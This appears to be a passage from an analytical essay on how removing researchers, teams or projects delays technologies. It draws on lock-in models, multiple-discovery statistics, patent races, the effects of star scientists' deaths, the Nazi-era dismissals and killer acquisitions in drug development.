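Ord's 2014 essay gives reasons for working both early and late. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant problems less clearly. Someone who starts early may choose the wrong problem or approach, do work that others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research on existential risk is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later.

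But early work is worth more if it corrects the direction of a whole effort, improves people's skills or increases the amount of work that others do later. Ord suggests that one hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, and that using labour to produce growth now could plausibly be worth ten times as much as using it later. These are rough guesses about a different subject, but the distinction between work that builds a field's capacity and other work also applies to a young technology. When a founding team leaves, counting its experiments may exaggerate the loss. If the team was doing most of the teaching, though, the loss may be larger than its share of the researchers suggests.

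#### Steps that have to come in order

Ord also discusses *serial depth*, the number of steps people must finish one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If research is like this, adding a thousand people in the final year may achieve little, and a slow start could delay its completion.

How much of an early loss a field's later growth makes up depends on what limits the later steps. Suppose only the founders can do the first step, which takes one year with three teams and eighteen months with two. If each later step takes a fixed time however many people work on it, as a trial that has to follow patients for five years does, losing one team makes the technology arrive six months late. If larger teams can do the later steps faster, growth from outside makes up nearly all of the lost time. In the ten-year model, starting the second step six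 months late delays the technology by less than half a day.

Steps that take a fixed time preserve a delay whether it happens early or midway, so they explain why an early setback persists but don't show that it is worse than a later one. Serial depth was the factor Ord was least certain about. The business examples Ord knew of involved a couple of years at most, which would justify starting some projects early, but not decades early.

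#### Know-how and minimum size

When only a few people hold a field's know-how, growth from outside can come to depend on the people already in the field, because newcomers contribute little until someone teaches them. Warner and Caliskan-Demirag (2011), in *An Agent-Based Computational Economics Approach To Technology Adoption Timing*, explain that firms cannot always copy an innovation quickly because they need related knowledge to recognise what is valuable in someone else's work and apply it, and acquiring that knowledge takes time and money. Patents, reverse-engineered products and workers who change jobs all spread know-how, but they mainly help firms that already know something about the subject.

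As with accumulated experience in the race models, the loss is worst when the departing team has shared little of what it knows. This can happen in a field of any age. Even when only the founders have the skill, they can sometimes teach it before they leave.

A young field may also die out. Suppose each team leads to another new team about twice as often as a team closes, independently of the other teams. Such a field usually grows, but an early run of closures can end it. If it starts with n teams, the chance of this is (1/2)^n, so starting with two teams instead of three raises the chance from one in eight to one in four. For a field that shrinks from 300 teams to 200, the chance is practically zero before and after.

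Losing a third of the teams therefore doubles the risk of extinction in the small field and leaves the large one safe. An old field that had shrunk to three teams would face the same risk. The risk is also higher if a field needs a minimum size to support a specialised supplier or a journal, because the remaining teams then depend on one another. If the field dies out, the delay lasts until somebody restarts it, though the work already published may make the second start easier.

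### Lock-in

An early loss can also decide which of two rival technologies people end up using. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two technologies that both get better as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

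At first, everyone picks their natural favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. Once B is far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the preference for A, and even A's natural supporters choose B. From then on B gains every new buyer and keeps getting better, so A never recovers. Arthur calls this *lock-in*, and it can happen even when A is the better technology.

Suppose buyers abandon their favourite when its rival is ten adopters ahead. The competition then follows the same rules as a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is ten tosses ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general formula for the chance of winning. In this example, if A leads by x adopters, its chance is (10 + x)/20. At a tie this is 50%, and one extra adopter raises it to 55%. Once B has locked in, an extra adopter of A does not change the outcome.

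An urn model shows the effect of early chance events more simply. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a broad family of urn models in which early random events select the outcome. The most basic urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. On average, the eventual share of red balls equals the current share.

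Adding one red ball at the start makes the urn two-thirds red, so it raises the expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding one red ball when the urn already holds 50 of each raises it from 50% to 50.5%. The early ball has more than thirty times the effect, again because it is one ball added to a few rather than to many. Adding 50 red balls to the urn of 100, the same proportion as adding one to two, also raises the expected share to 67%.

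The basic urn usually settles at a mixture of colours, but in Arthur's model one technology takes over. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (Franchini and Balzan, 2022) describes a simplified version of that model in which each customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. One of the two products then almost surely ends up with the whole market.

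When markets tip like this, losing an equal share can matter more later. In the earlier example, buyers switch at a lead of ten. If A and B are tied at three adopters each and one of A's had stayed away, A's chance of winning would be 45%. If they are tied at 60 each and a third of A's had stayed away, B would be 20 ahead and certain to win. Lock-in makes an early loss more harmful than losing the same share later only if the market has tipped by the later date, which age alone doesn't guarantee. Once it has tipped, the leader may lose a third of its adopters and still be comfortably ahead.

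The model is also about users rather than developers, so applying it to diversions requires assuming that an early developer might have produced the improvement that put one technology ahead. In a 1983 working version of the 1989 article, Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. If the designers had turned to other work, steam might have won. The petrol car could then have arrived decades later or never become common, but people would still have had cars at about the same time. The length of the delay therefore depends on whether the milestone is a particular design or the service it provides.

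Nuclear power is a similar case. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan attributes the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, largely to their head start in the US Navy, and notes that experts considered other designs better. If the light-water programme had lost developers before that head start, the world might have adopted a different reactor, but nuclear electricity would not necessarily have arrived much later.

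In Arthur's model, small subsidies cannot undo lock-in because the gap between the technologies keeps widening. A large enough subsidy can, though it may drive out the former leader. Lock-in also depends on returns continuing to rise. If the benefits of experience run out, both technologies can share the market. Arthur expected this for most ways of generating electricity, because good sites and other inputs become scarce. Cantner (2016) also shows that a market's movement towards one outcome can reverse under certain conditions. Under a stricter test in a FindLaw reference article, lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Continued use of an old technology is therefore weak evidence that an early accident caused lasting harm.

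### Whether resources pile up during a delay

Overhang is the catch-up argument applied to a pause, and the ten-year model shows how much time it could recover. Suppose the whole field stops for a year while growth from outside continues, so that all the people and resources that would have joined are ready when work resumes. A pause during the first year delays the technology's arrival by about 12 hours, while a pause from year nine to year ten delays it by seven months. If growth comes from within the field, nothing accumulates during the pause, and either pause delays arrival by a full year.

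These figures assume that newcomers keep preparing to enter a field where nobody is working, which is often unrealistic. Machines may get cheaper during a pause because other industries buy them, but a researcher who spends the year on something else does not gain an extra year of labour to make up for it, and may not return to the field at all.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) tested the general argument against history by searching several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by fast growth because the inputs had improved. The closest example was the land speed record. Progress largely stopped between 1939 and 1963, at first because the Second World War moved industry to more urgent work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose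 very rapidly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before stalling again.

The case fits the conditions for overhang unusually well. Record-breaking cars used hardly any of the world's jet engines, so the pause in racing did not slow the engines' development. Little money went into the records, which may be why nobody fitted a jet engine earlier. A reader of the *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* discussion proposed naval shipbuilding between the world wars as another example. Someone replied that only the US Navy showed anything similar, and that a navy's tonnage probably depends more on international politics than on technology.

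Other graphs show progress slowing and then speeding up, but the slowdowns happened because the technology itself had become difficult. Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, then caught up with its trend. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Neither case shows what happens when people stop for some other reason.

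AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Temporary restrictions often become permanent or leave stricter rules behind. Investors lose interest, students choose other careers, and specialists who have moved elsewhere are slow to come back. If the paused field was a major customer for its main input, suppliers also have less reason to improve that input. One commenter at AI Impacts offered a simpler explanation, which is that progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, and that research stops during a pause.

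The search required unusually fast growth after a pause, which is a demanding test, and many of the graphs had no clear trend to begin with. It also covered pauses that affected most of a field, whereas diverting one team leaves others at work. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that a field will automatically make up lost time. A field is most likely to catch up when the missing input is a product that other industries buy in large quantities, and least likely when it is knowledge that only the absent people would have produced.

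## How often a second inventor was close behind

Losing a team causes little delay if somebody else was about to do the same work. People have often made the same discovery independently, and the time between the first discovery and the second is a rough guide to how much later it would have come without the first discoverer. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had spent that year on something else, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time.

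In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in which two or more people had independently made the same invention or discovery. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the conditions are right and do not depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton called them "multiples" and pointed out that the idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all stated it.

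These lists are weaker evidence about delay than they seem. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the inventors in most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases succeeded within the same decade, but if the second inventor was nine years behind, losing the first could still cause a nine-year delay. Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and "an appreciable number of investigators" are concentrating on the problem. A field of three teams may not meet the second condition. A list of multiples also doesn't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer.

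### How many discoverers to expect

If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery in a given period, the number who make it follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is m, the formula is:

chance of exactly k discoverers = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With k = 0 this becomes e^(−m), the chance that nobody makes the discovery. If one person leaves and the expected number of other discoverers is 3, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery is 5%. That chance rises to 37% if the expected number is 1, and to 90% if it is 0.1.

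The race model gives the same formula, where m is the number of remaining teams times each team's hazard rate times the number of years. For two remaining teams, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year, m is 0.4 over two years and 2 over ten. The chance that neither has succeeded is 67% after two years and 14% after ten.

Historians can also use the distribution to estimate how many possible discoveries nobody made. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two is m/3. If a list has one triple for every three doubles, m is 1, and nobody made 37% of the discoveries that were possible in that period.

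The psychologist Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, reports that a Poisson model suggested by Price accounts for almost all the variation in the collections of multiples by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. Simonton inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries had never been made. A second analysis, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, supported chance as the main explanation over the theory that the state of knowledge makes discoveries inevitable.

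This inference relies on strong assumptions. Simonton suspects that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If they miss more doubles than triples, the true m is lower than the lists imply. Discoveries also differ in difficulty. If m is 2 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half, 52% go unmade, compared with only 35% if m is 1.05, the same average, for all of them.

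The formula can also test the equal-share version of the claim. When a third of the potential discoverers leave, m falls by a third:

| Expected discoverers before the loss | Chance that nobody succeeds, before | Chance that nobody succeeds, after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 9 |
| 1.2 | 30% | 45% | 15 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 82% | 8 |
| 0.03 | 97% | 98% | 1 |

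The loss does the most damage when the field could expect slightly more than one discoverer. If it could expect six, the others will almost certainly succeed anyway, and if it could expect only 0.03, success was unlikely even without the loss. A field that grows from the bottom row to the top would be most vulnerable partway through, rather than at the start. But the table shows only whether the discovery arrives within the period. In the race model, the average delay is still longest in the bottom row, where the original wait was longest.

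### Discoveries with only one discoverer

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often discoveries in general have more than one independent discoverer. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, a rival would beat them on about 2.5% of projects. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found that two teams had been working on the same protein at the same time for 2.9% of proteins. The researchers could see this overlap because biologists who work out a protein's shape submit it to a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until publication.

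Clancy converted these figures into waiting times. If a rival has a 2–3% chance of publishing first during a one-year project, and that yearly chance stays the same after the researcher gives up, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes the result within 20 years. If the 2–3% chance is spread over a two-year project instead, the chance that nobody else publishes in that time is 74–82%. In the race model, a rate of 2–3% a year means an expected wait of 33 to 50 years.

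Important discoveries probably have more people looking for them. In the structural biologists' database, more teams worked on proteins likely to attract many citations, and the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy suggests that a rival might have a 10% chance each year of making an important discovery, which would reduce the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years to 12%. The 10% is illustrative, not measured, but it shows how the long lists of famous multiples and the low rates in ordinary research could both be right.

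Potter checked about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, all made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, somebody else had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. In 72 of these, or 38% of the whole sample, somebody else had succeeded or come close. Seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

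The other 33 cases are less reassuring. Bell Labs applied for a patent on the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Almost certainly no one could have built Lilienfeld's device with the materials of the time, so his patent doesn't show that a working transistor was close.

A technology can go unbuilt for years even when many people have had the idea and the parts exist. Gwern's *Timing Technology* gives the example of virtual reality, which people foresaw in the 1950s and repeatedly tried to build. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, thought that someone could have built its Rift headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention.

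### Patent races

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified the losers of patent races as well as the winners. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. During that time, a second firm may apply to patent the same invention without knowing that it is too late. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application as the reason. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million documents written by examiners for these rejections and paired the applications that firms had filed within 18 months of each other.

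They found that 10–11% of patents were in a race. Each race has a leader and a follower, so the share of patents with a follower close behind is probably nearer half that. For those inventions, diverting the leader would have delayed the part that both applications covered by less than 18 months. It might have delayed the rest for longer, because the applications usually overlapped only partly. About two thirds of followers still received a patent, which covered what remained after they lost the contested claims.

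Thompson and Kuhn compared pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other, where the order was close to random. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do follow-on research and did 14% more of it, as measured by later patents in which a firm cited its own earlier one. The losers' later work moved further from the original invention. The outcome of a single race had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits, since large firms win and lose many races.

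These results suggest that having a second inventor close behind limits delays to an invention more than delays to its improvements. If the loser of a race does 100 units of follow-on research, the winner does 114, for a total of 214. Had the winner never entered, the other firm would have won and might have done 114 units. The invention would have arrived at most 18 months late, but the two firms' follow-on research would have fallen by nearly half. Others might have made up the difference.

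Legal disputes over who invented something first provide older evidence. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first to apply, and the patent office settled rival claims in a procedure called an *interference*. *An Empirical Investigation of Patent Races* (Cohen and Ishii, 2005) studied 624 of these cases from 1988 to 1994. The cases had 1,331 applicants in total, so at least 541 of them involved only two. Even when the first inventor had a close rival, then, there was usually only one.

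Interferences are much rarer than the races that Thompson and Kuhn counted. Clancy compared 1,329 decisions with 6.3 million successful applications and got a rate of 0.02%. Cohen and Ishii think such disputes reflect only a small share of races, because a race with a clear winner doesn't lead to one. Many second applicants also drop the disputed claims to avoid legal fees, which Thompson and Kuhn say are typically more than $650,000.

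The two studies also disagree about where races are common. Cohen and Ishii found more disputes in industries where patents give strong protection. Thompson and Kuhn found the highest share of patents in races in computing, at 15.7%, and the lowest in biotechnology, at 4.9%, although biotechnology patents are easier to enforce. Cohen and Ishii argue that their pattern reflects how often firms duplicate research, but it may arise because firms fight more often over patents that are worth more. Thompson and Kuhn's method probably measures frequency better because it counts races even when nobody pays for a dispute, although it also counts pairs that overlap only slightly.

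Cohen and Ishii also found evidence that established firms are slow to apply for patents, which fits the theory that they gain less than challengers from a new product because it replaces one they already sell. If that theory is right, the gap between two applications may understate the delay from diverting a challenger, because an established firm might have waited even longer without the competition.

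### Discoveries that seem ahead of their time

Participants in two online discussions, in 2019 and 2024, looked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Their candidates included general relativity, Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, Barbara McClintock's discovery that genes can move around the genome, and Charles Goodyear's method of hardening rubber. Potter's account partly supports the Goodyear example, because the other inventor of the process, Thomas Hancock, apparently began work only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

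Mendel's case is the easiest to test because other scientists ignored his work. He published the results of his pea-breeding experiments in 1866, and hardly anyone used them until 1900, when three botanists reported similar findings. If the chance of rediscovery had been constant, three rediscoveries in one year after none in the previous 33 would have been very unlikely. Mendel's laws of inheritance must have been much easier to find, or to recognise, in 1900 than in 1870.

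A discovery made far ahead of everyone else can have little effect until others catch up. Without Mendel, the first correct statement of the laws of inheritance might have come 34 years later, but genetics as a working science would probably have started at about the same time, because it began with the rediscovery of those laws. Similarly, most geneticists dismissed McClintock's evidence for moving genes in the 1940s and accepted it only after molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s.

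In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at the final equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, within days of Einstein. But Hilbert was building on Einstein's earlier work, including a 1907 principle linking gravity to acceleration and a 1913 paper with Marcel Grossmann that treated gravity as the curvature of space and time. If Einstein had left physics in late 1915, the equations might have arrived only days late, but if he had left in 1906, Hilbert would not have had those ideas to build on. One participant had heard that the theory might in that case have waited until the 1970s, but admitted this was dubious hearsay.

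In this case, an early departure would have mattered more than a later one, because Einstein's early work gave the later rival a problem to solve. This is only one case, and nobody knows how long the early delay would have been, but other multiple discoveries may have a similar history. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes discoveries as products of continuing exchange within a scientific community. Two people who finish independently may both have started from a third person's work, and diverting that person could have delayed them both.

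One participant in the 2024 discussion accepted that others might have published Shannon's main results almost as early, but thought that he had opened a subfield and largely completed it. The participant estimated that this normally takes five to ten people between five and twenty years. A list that records only who reached the first result would not show how much longer the rest of the subfield might have taken without him.

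### What the records leave out

Publication makes it hard to tell whether a lone discoverer had rivals. Once a result is public, others have little reason to keep looking for it, so somebody who was six months behind may leave no record. Mendel's case is unusual because his published work was neglected, which left others free to make the discovery again. Clancy describes a study of the US patent office's switch to publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. Applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%, presumably because some inventors learned that they were too late.

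Evidence from the Cold War is less affected by this problem, since many Soviet results did not reach American mathematicians. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one question for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such questions. So a discovery can go unmade for decades even when nobody has been discouraged from looking for it. But Clancy doubts that the opening of Soviet mathematics greatly changed the overall quality of mathematics. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

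People also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge points out that two people may have the same idea but reach it by different routes and describe it in different words. The looser the definition, the more discoveries count as multiples rather than the work of a lone discoverer.

Patent records leave out the projects that matter most to a study of diversion. Thompson and Kuhn's method cannot detect a race in which one firm drops out before applying for a patent, and if every firm abandons a technology early, there may be no applications at all. Historical lists of inventions also leave out abandoned projects. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. Green fluorescent protein, a candidate from the 2024 discussion, fits this description. A scientist found it while studying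 how jellyfish glow, and biologists later used it to mark proteins inside cells. Potter replies that multiples were common even though the sample of major inventions included some whose importance emerged late. Potter acknowledges that this is only weak evidence, and the sample could not have included inventions that nobody ever made.

None of these studies compares young fields with mature ones. Potter found little change in the rate of multiples between 1800 and 1970, but each decade included both new and old fields. Thompson and Kuhn suggest that differences in technology life cycles, patent strength and the number of competitors might explain why races are three times as common in computing as in biotechnology, but they don't test these explanations. The protein data show that popular problems within a single field have more rivals working on them, but not whether the number of rivals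 depends on the field's age.

Young fields may contain more of the discoveries that Clancy considers fragile, because nobody yet knows which results will matter. But an exciting new field could also attract more rivals than a routine problem in an old field.

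## What happened when scientists or projects were removed

Records of simultaneous invention can show that a second inventor was close behind, but they cannot show how other people respond when someone leaves a field. Economists have studied this using events that removed scientists or projects. Scientists die suddenly or lose their posts for political reasons, and companies close projects for commercial ones. Researchers can compare what followed with the record of similar scientists, departments or projects that carried on.

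### When an eminent scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists ("stars") who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They followed the stars' coauthors at US medical schools, a total of 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor. They compared each coauthor with a researcher at a similar career stage and with a similar publication rate who had coauthored with a living star. After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5–8% and did not recover.

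The fall was steeper for coauthors whose topics were close to the star's. Recent and close collaborators lost only slightly more output than the others, which suggests that the main problem was not the loss of help on current projects. Coauthors of stars who were well connected to the agency that funds most of this research lost no more than other coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. The average star had 47 coauthors. If each lost 5–8% of their output, their combined loss equaled the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

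Coauthors are only part of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) also studied the other scientists in it. They took the papers that each star published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same subject from their keywords, titles and abstracts. Each resulting group counted as a subfield. The deaths of 452 stars between 1975 and 2003 affected 3,076 subfields, which they compared with 31,142 subfields built the same way around living stars' papers.

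In the subfields that lost a star, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers than the comparison group would predict. The earlier study found a fall of only 5–8%, but it counted coauthors' papers on all subjects, so some collaborators had probably moved to other topics. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The total rose by 5.2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.5% to a rise of 11%.

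Collaborators' output can fall without the field's output falling because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield that had been publishing 100 papers a year, collaborators would go from writing 11 to about 9, while everyone else would go from 89 to about 97. Even if nobody else had responded for five years, the collaborators' lost papers would have added up to only about six weeks of the subfield's output. But everyone else had fully made up for them by the fifth year.

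Most of the new papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and the increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited. Replacement in these subfields was therefore quite effective, but it may not have preserved the star's own line of research. A technology that depended on that line could still arrive late even if the number of papers held steady.

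#### How much of the star's work the newcomers replaced

The count of papers leaves out any the star wrote, before or after the death. This matters little unless the star was one of only a few authors. If a star had been writing 5 papers for every 100 by other people, the 5.2% rise in other people's papers would just replace the star's.

Newcomers responded more when the star had been important to the subfield. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 13% where the star's share of the subfield's papers was above the median, and by 6.5% where it was below. But if a star had been writing a third of all the papers, there would have been 50 by the star for every 100 by others. With a 13% rise among outsiders and the usual fall among collaborators, the others would then write about 109. That increase would replace less than a fifth of the star's work, and the total would drop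 from 150 to 109. This calculation applies an average response to a more extreme case than most in the data, but it shows why the study's main result cannot be assumed to hold for a field of three teams.

Newcomers were also easy to find. The median subfield contained only about 58 papers when the star died, but it belonged to a profession with more than 200,000 faculty members at US medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2015. Many people in neighbouring subfields already had most of the necessary training. A young technology may have equally few papers but no neighbouring field of people with similar training, especially if only a few people have the know-how.

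Close-knit subfields may have attracted fewer newcomers after losing a star. Among subfields that lost a particularly eminent star, outsiders' papers rose by 22% where the existing papers were loosely related and by 7% where they were closely related, although the difference could be due to chance. The increase also seemed smaller where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels. Very few of the stars had themselves controlled funding or edited journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure on his or her own subject.

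This resembles the patent race in which a second firm stays out because the leader has a head start. Azoulay and colleagues add that a dominant scientist may be useful when a field is beginning, by giving everyone shared assumptions and methods to build on. If so, losing that person early could do more harm than losing an equally dominant one later, though they did not test this.

The newcomers wrote more in the subfield of the star scientist who had died and correspondingly less elsewhere, so their total output did not increase and the loss moved to other subjects. For predicting when a particular technology will arrive, only the increase in its own field matters.

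### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the prospects of their research. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared these losses with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings during the Second World War.

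Losing 10% of a department's scientific staff reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output varied. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by a quarter as much, 0.05 standard deviations. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted. Losing the same share of a field's capacity can therefore reduce output by very different amounts, depending on whether the field loses people or equipment.

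That ranking may not hold today. Waldinger notes in a summary for the London School of Economics that research now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. In *The returns to physical capital*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) observe that economists usually recommend raising research productivity through more skilled people and better access to existing knowledge, and that this advice comes from studies such as those of scientists' dismissals and deaths. In a field where only a few organisations own the necessary machines, losing a machine could matter more than it did to a German chemistry department in the 1940s.

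A lasting loss to a department isn't necessarily a lasting loss to its field. Many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, and other universities may have taken up the research their old departments dropped. Waldinger's results therefore show how hard it was for a particular institution to replace good scientists, but they don't directly measure how much any discovery was delayed.

In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to study the colleagues who stayed. The data covered physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues in the same department, even very good ones, had no detectable effect on a scientist's own productivity. An early version of the paper found that professors depended strongly on good coauthors, which fits the evidence from sudden deaths. Scientists seem to be hurt more by losing someone who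 shares their ideas than by losing someone who only works in the same department.

The early version also found that the quality of a department's professors mattered a lot for its PhD students, which is evidence for growth from within. Established professors can keep going after a colleague leaves because they have contacts elsewhere, but students depend on the people around them. Counting only the remaining professors' output would miss this damage, which shows up years later in the students' careers.

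In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied the effect of émigré chemists' arrival in the US. They compared patents by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents by US inventors in the fields of other German chemists. US patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers rather than making existing ones more productive.

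The émigrés' arrival drew newcomers into their fields, but in the study of star scientists who died, newcomers entered because the stars were gone. One plausible explanation for this apparent contradiction is that the émigrés brought skills that were scarce in the United States, while the stars led subfields that many American scientists could already enter. If so, a leading scientist attracts people to a field when few others can teach it and deters them once many can, so losing that person would do more harm in a young field. But neither study compared fields of different ages, and the German one measured the effect of gaining scientists, which may not be the reverse of the effect of losing them.

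### When a buyer closes a drug project

Companies remove projects as well as people. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma asked whether drug companies buy smaller firms to shut down future competitors. They tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades, including after a project changed owners. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's portfolio if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism.

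Projects bought by a company with an overlapping drug were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects bought by other companies. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at about the same rate. Overlapping projects were also more likely to stop immediately and for good, and there was no sign that buyers kept them going at a slower pace.

Other explanations fit the data less well. The result also held for firms with only one project, so it doesn't depend on buyers keeping the best of several projects and dropping the rest. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers wanted the firms for their staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions, about 46 to 63 a year. Without their effect, the industry's overall rate of drug development would be more than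 4% higher.

The closures were concentrated in markets with little competition. In an earlier presentation, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2018) estimated that overlap reduced the yearly chance of further development by about 1.8 percentage points in such markets, and found no clear reduction in crowded ones. This is evidence about the buyer's motive, not about whether losing a project matters more when there are few of them. A company gains more from removing a competitor when it sells the only drug for a condition than when it already has ten competitors, because it has larger profits to protect.

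The study also does not measure how much later a treatment arrived. In 2013 Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor called Synacthen and did not develop it. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that Questcor had bought it to protect the monopoly. Patients lost the chance of a competing and perhaps cheaper drug, but a drug of that type was already on sale, so the purchase did not delay the first drug of its kind.

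Many closed projects would have failed anyway. Phase II trials are usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16% of drugs that enter them reach the US market. Closing six projects at that stage therefore removes about one future drug on average, and someone else may be developing a similar one.

A killer acquisition also makes replacement harder than an ordinary diversion does. When a laboratory turns to other work, its rivals can often hire its staff or continue from its published results. A buyer that closes a project keeps the legal rights to it, and so can stop anyone else from developing that drug. Buyers also choose which firms to acquire, so the projects are not selected at random. Cunningham and colleagues say that they aimed to uncover a motive, and that assigning projects to companies at random would probably have had different effects.

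### How rivals respond to a failed drug trial

In the cases so far, losing a colleague gave the people who remained little reason to think worse of the research, since a scientist's heart attack, for example, is not evidence against a theory. But when a company abandons a drug because it did not work, companies with similar drugs learn something about their own chances.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how drug developers react to a rival's failure. The study followed 10,639 projects in phase II trials from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. It compared projects whose rivals had announced a failure within the past two quarters with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose rivals had not. All the failures involved approaches that had not yet produced an approved drug for that disease.

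| Failed drug compared with the rival's drug | Change in the rival's chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change on average |

In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and gave Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, which it had obtained by buying another company for $1.25 billion.

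However, most rivals carried on. The average project had a 1.2% chance of stopping in any quarter. Doubling that chance for two quarters would stop between two and three more projects than usual out of every hundred closely related ones. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from each other's failures, phase II trials would have run for 3.7% longer in total. Two drugs with the same flaw may also fail separately at about the same time, so it is hard to be sure that the first failure caused the second project to stop. Krieger ran several checks and concluded that such coincidences did not explain the results.

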